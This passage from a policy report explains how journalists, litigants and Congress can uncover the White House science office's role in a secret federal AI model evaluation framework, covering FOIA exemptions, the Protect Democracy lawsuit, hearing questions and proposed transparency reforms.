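The date of 2034 comes from the Presidential Records Act, which opens most White House papers to requests five years after a President leaves office and lets him restrict some for up to 12. Even that date is uncertain, because in spring 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the White House need not comply with the Act. Two groups sued over the opinion on April 6 (Bloomberg Government, *Trump White House Hit With Suit Over Preserving Official Records*, 2026). If the opinion stands, the Act would not oblige Kratsios to preserve his papers as science adviser.

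OSTP cannot refuse to search for a message under the Freedom of Information Act just because it is in a private account. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the office in a case about its director, John Holdren, who had kept work emails in an account at his former employer. Holdren was also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, but the ruling did not depend on that.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

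The best test so far is a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over democratic norms. On August 7, 2026, it asked OSTP, ONCD, the Treasury and Commerce's export-control bureau for the text of the framework, the participants, the terms and the legal authority. On August 17, OSTP replied that the group had to deliver its request another way, although the group had emailed it to the office's designated address. The group resubmitted the request on August 25 and sued all four agencies on September 1, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

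OSTP then moved quickly, and by September 15 it had released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the fact that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. That is still useful, because the press accounts had not named Kratsios as a participant. The release also means OSTP treated at least some correspondence involving him as its own records. The pages do not show what he argued for, or that he asked OpenAI for anything.

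The government refused to release the main documents on October 30. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The details come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary on a small website of the government's letter and its Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The letter covers all four defendants. It withholds 30 records, or 60 pages, in full:

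- A seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft executive order, dated May 24, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority.
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, which identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The last group matters most. The index describes officials replying to companies about which partners were cleared, starting the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and continuing for two weeks after GPT-6 Astra's first release. The White House told reporters in July that it did not approve releases, and OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" its partners' names. If Bot Mutiny's summary is accurate, the government was clearing early customers, even if it did not approve the wide releases. According to the index, the companies sent their customer lists to ONCD,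 which suggests that OSTP was not running this process.

### How strong the exemptions are

The government relied on four exemptions, and some of its claims look stronger than others.

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, and in its letter the government warns of "grave damage to national security". But in August an official had described the framework as unclassified, saying this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House had also gone over it with company staff. Officials may have classified the framework after someone requested it, which is sometimes allowed, or the file may contain a classified part that the companies did not see. A judge will probably want to know which explanation is correct.

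Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects what companies tell the government about cyber threats. That protection fits a report of a software flaw much better than it fits a set of rules the government wrote.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers confidential commercial information. It is probably the government's best argument for withholding the emails about partners, because companies normally keep customer lists private. It would not stop a developer, or a partner not bound by a confidentiality agreement, from disclosing the arrangement.

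Exemption 5 protects internal advice, legal advice and communications with the President. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told the Daily Signal that ONCD, OSTP and the other agencies involved "do not have executive privilege". He is right that they are agencies, but agency files can contain privileged communications with the President. The better argument for release is that the framework is finished and in use. Courts generally do not let agencies withhold rules they apply as if they were still advice. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated well beyond the President's advisers.

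Exemption 5 also covers only communications within the government, with narrow exceptions. An email from OSTP asking OpenAI to limit a release would therefore be easier to get than OSTP's internal discussion of whether to send it.

By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

### Writing a better request

Protect Democracy's narrowed request does not ask for the June request to OpenAI. It covers the framework, the terms for joining the Treasury's clearinghouse, the trusted partners and the legal authority. Someone who wants to know what OSTP did about GPT-5.6 should file a new request:

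- Ask for communications between OSTP and OpenAI about the release of GPT-5.6 from June 1 to July 9, 2026. Name Kratsios and Klein, and include texts, calendar entries, call notes and messages in personal accounts.
- Ask for OSTP's internal discussions in a separate request, so that arguments over Exemption 5 do not hold up the emails to the company.
- Send a parallel request to ONCD and Commerce. If Kratsios's copy of an email counts as a White House paper, the copy in another agency's files may still be open.
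- Follow OSTP's current delivery instructions and get written confirmation. Protect Democracy lost 18 days over this.

The first item in Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) is a good model for a records request. It identifies one document by its purpose, its date and the official statement that it exists, which makes it hard for an agency to call the request vague.

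Requesters will probably still have to wait. The government's FOIA backlog reached a record in fiscal 2025, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. A developer might release several more models in that time.

Lobbying reports are quicker to check. Companies that lobby must file them every quarter and name the federal offices they contacted, so OpenAI's reports for April to September 2026 may list OSTP. But the reports give only the general subject, and a company doesn't have to report every reply to an official's question.

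### What Congress can ask

A congressional committee can demand records that an agency may withhold from the public, because FOIA's exemptions do not authorize withholding information from Congress. The executive branch can still claim privilege, and an individual member without a committee's backing has little more power than any other requester.

Kratsios does testify. U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-284* lists him under both titles, director and assistant to the President. This lets him answer as one and decline as the other, so members should ask about OSTP's dealings with companies and not about his advice to Trump. For the January 2026 hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) prepared questions such as how OSTP was coordinating agencies on the AI Action Plan, which invite a general answer. Narrower questions would be harder to evade:

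- Did anyone at OSTP contact OpenAI about limiting GPT-5.6? Who did so, on what date, and at whose suggestion?
- Has the NSA director consulted Kratsios about a particular model, and where is the record?
- Has OSTP ever proposed a trusted partner or objected to one?

The committee held its hearing on July 22, two weeks after the wide release of GPT-5.6, so the transcript and any written answers are the first place to look.

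Letters from members of Congress are a weaker check because officials can ignore them without legal consequences. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Ashley Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials in October to ask about the industry's influence on the framework. The refusal of October 30 suggests that their letter had not changed the administration's position. When Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to back such questions with subpoenas.

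In July, the Congressional Research Service noted that the order leaves unclear who should do technical work such as building the benchmark, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new clearinghouse. It also suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affected other companies' compliance. The answer would help settle whether "de facto licensing" is a fair description.

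Congress can also use OSTP's budget to oversee the process. In 2011 it barred OSTP from spending money on bilateral dealings with China. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that OSTP had broken the ban, and Congress cut OSTP's budget by about a third for the following year. Congress could similarly bar OSTP from spending money to request release limits unless it reports each request to a committee.

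### Who could sue

A developer is the most obvious plaintiff, but it could challenge a request only by arguing that the request was coercive. If the government issues an order like the Commerce directive instead, the export-control statute bars most ordinary claims against it.

Customers can sue over a government order that cuts off their service, as Legion LegalTech did in June. If the government only requested the cutoff, they would have the same trouble proving causation as the social media users in *Murthy*. A rival company left off a partner list would face the same problem. The emails listed in the Vaughn index could help such a company, especially if one showed that a developer had proposed the company as a partner and officials had removed it from the list.

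A reporter or citizen who simply thinks the process is unfair cannot sue over it, because federal courts require a personal injury. Individual legislators usually fail for a similar reason. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that six members of Congress could not challenge a law that weakened their votes. A FOIA suit avoids the problem, since the refusal to hand over records is itself the injury. The judge can also read the withheld documents in private and decide whether the exemptions apply.

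### Proposed repairs

The Federation of American Scientists published a memo by one of its policy fellows with two proposals that would work within the existing order. The administration could adopt both without new legislation.

Under the first proposal, NIST would invite public comments and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. OSTP could comment like any other office, but an OSTP official would find it harder to make a phone call and keep a qualified company off a list.

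The memo also proposes using outside assessors. The NSA director now helps set the benchmark and decides which models have passed it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would assign each test to a federally funded research centre, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The centre would run the model in a secure environment, keep full logs, and report whether the model exceeds the threshold or the result is undetermined. The NSA director would still decide which models pass. The memo estimates that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

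Kratsios would benefit from this, because he could ask to see a written technical report when the NSA director consulted him. But the centres would be independent only of the developers, since they depend on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Their reports would also be classified, so the public would learn nothing new.

De Mooy's proposals would constrain OSTP more. She wants a fixed time limit for each review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Each review would end in a written decision with reasons, which the developer could appeal to another authority. A request like the one for GPT-5.6 would then have to become a formal decision or lapse. The government would also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. She suggests that a failure to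 report should trigger a notice to an inspector general or Congress. OSTP has no inspector general, so the notice would have to go to Congress.

Legislation could go further. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 was still a discussion draft when the Congressional Research Service described it in July. According to De Mooy, it would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, and cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer could calculate that figure before training, so it would not need to ask the NSA whether its model was covered. She warns that the threshold is only a rough screen, because later training can make a model more dangerous without taking it past 10²⁶ operations. Neither she nor the Congressional Research Service describes a role for OSTP in the draft. If testing became a legal duty, developers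 would have less reason to treat a White House adviser's request as the main requirement they have to meet.

Other bills would give the government stronger powers or more information. The Federation of American Scientists mentions bipartisan legislation that raised the possibility of shutting down dangerous AI systems. Developers would probably take OSTP's requests more seriously if refusing could lead to a shutdown, even if another official held that power. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require Commerce to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident, which would give committees a reason to ask what OSTP knew. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

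In a September 16 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government. OSTP could not enforce such standards under its current statute, so Congress would have to assign enforcement to an existing regulator or create a new one.

None of these proposals would require OSTP to disclose its own contacts with developers, which is what an outsider most needs to know. Another White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, already discloses such contacts. It is the part of OMB that reviews draft regulations, and it posts its meetings with outside groups online, with the date, subject and attendees' names. OSTP could publish a similar log that leaves out technical details but still shows who asked a developer to wait.
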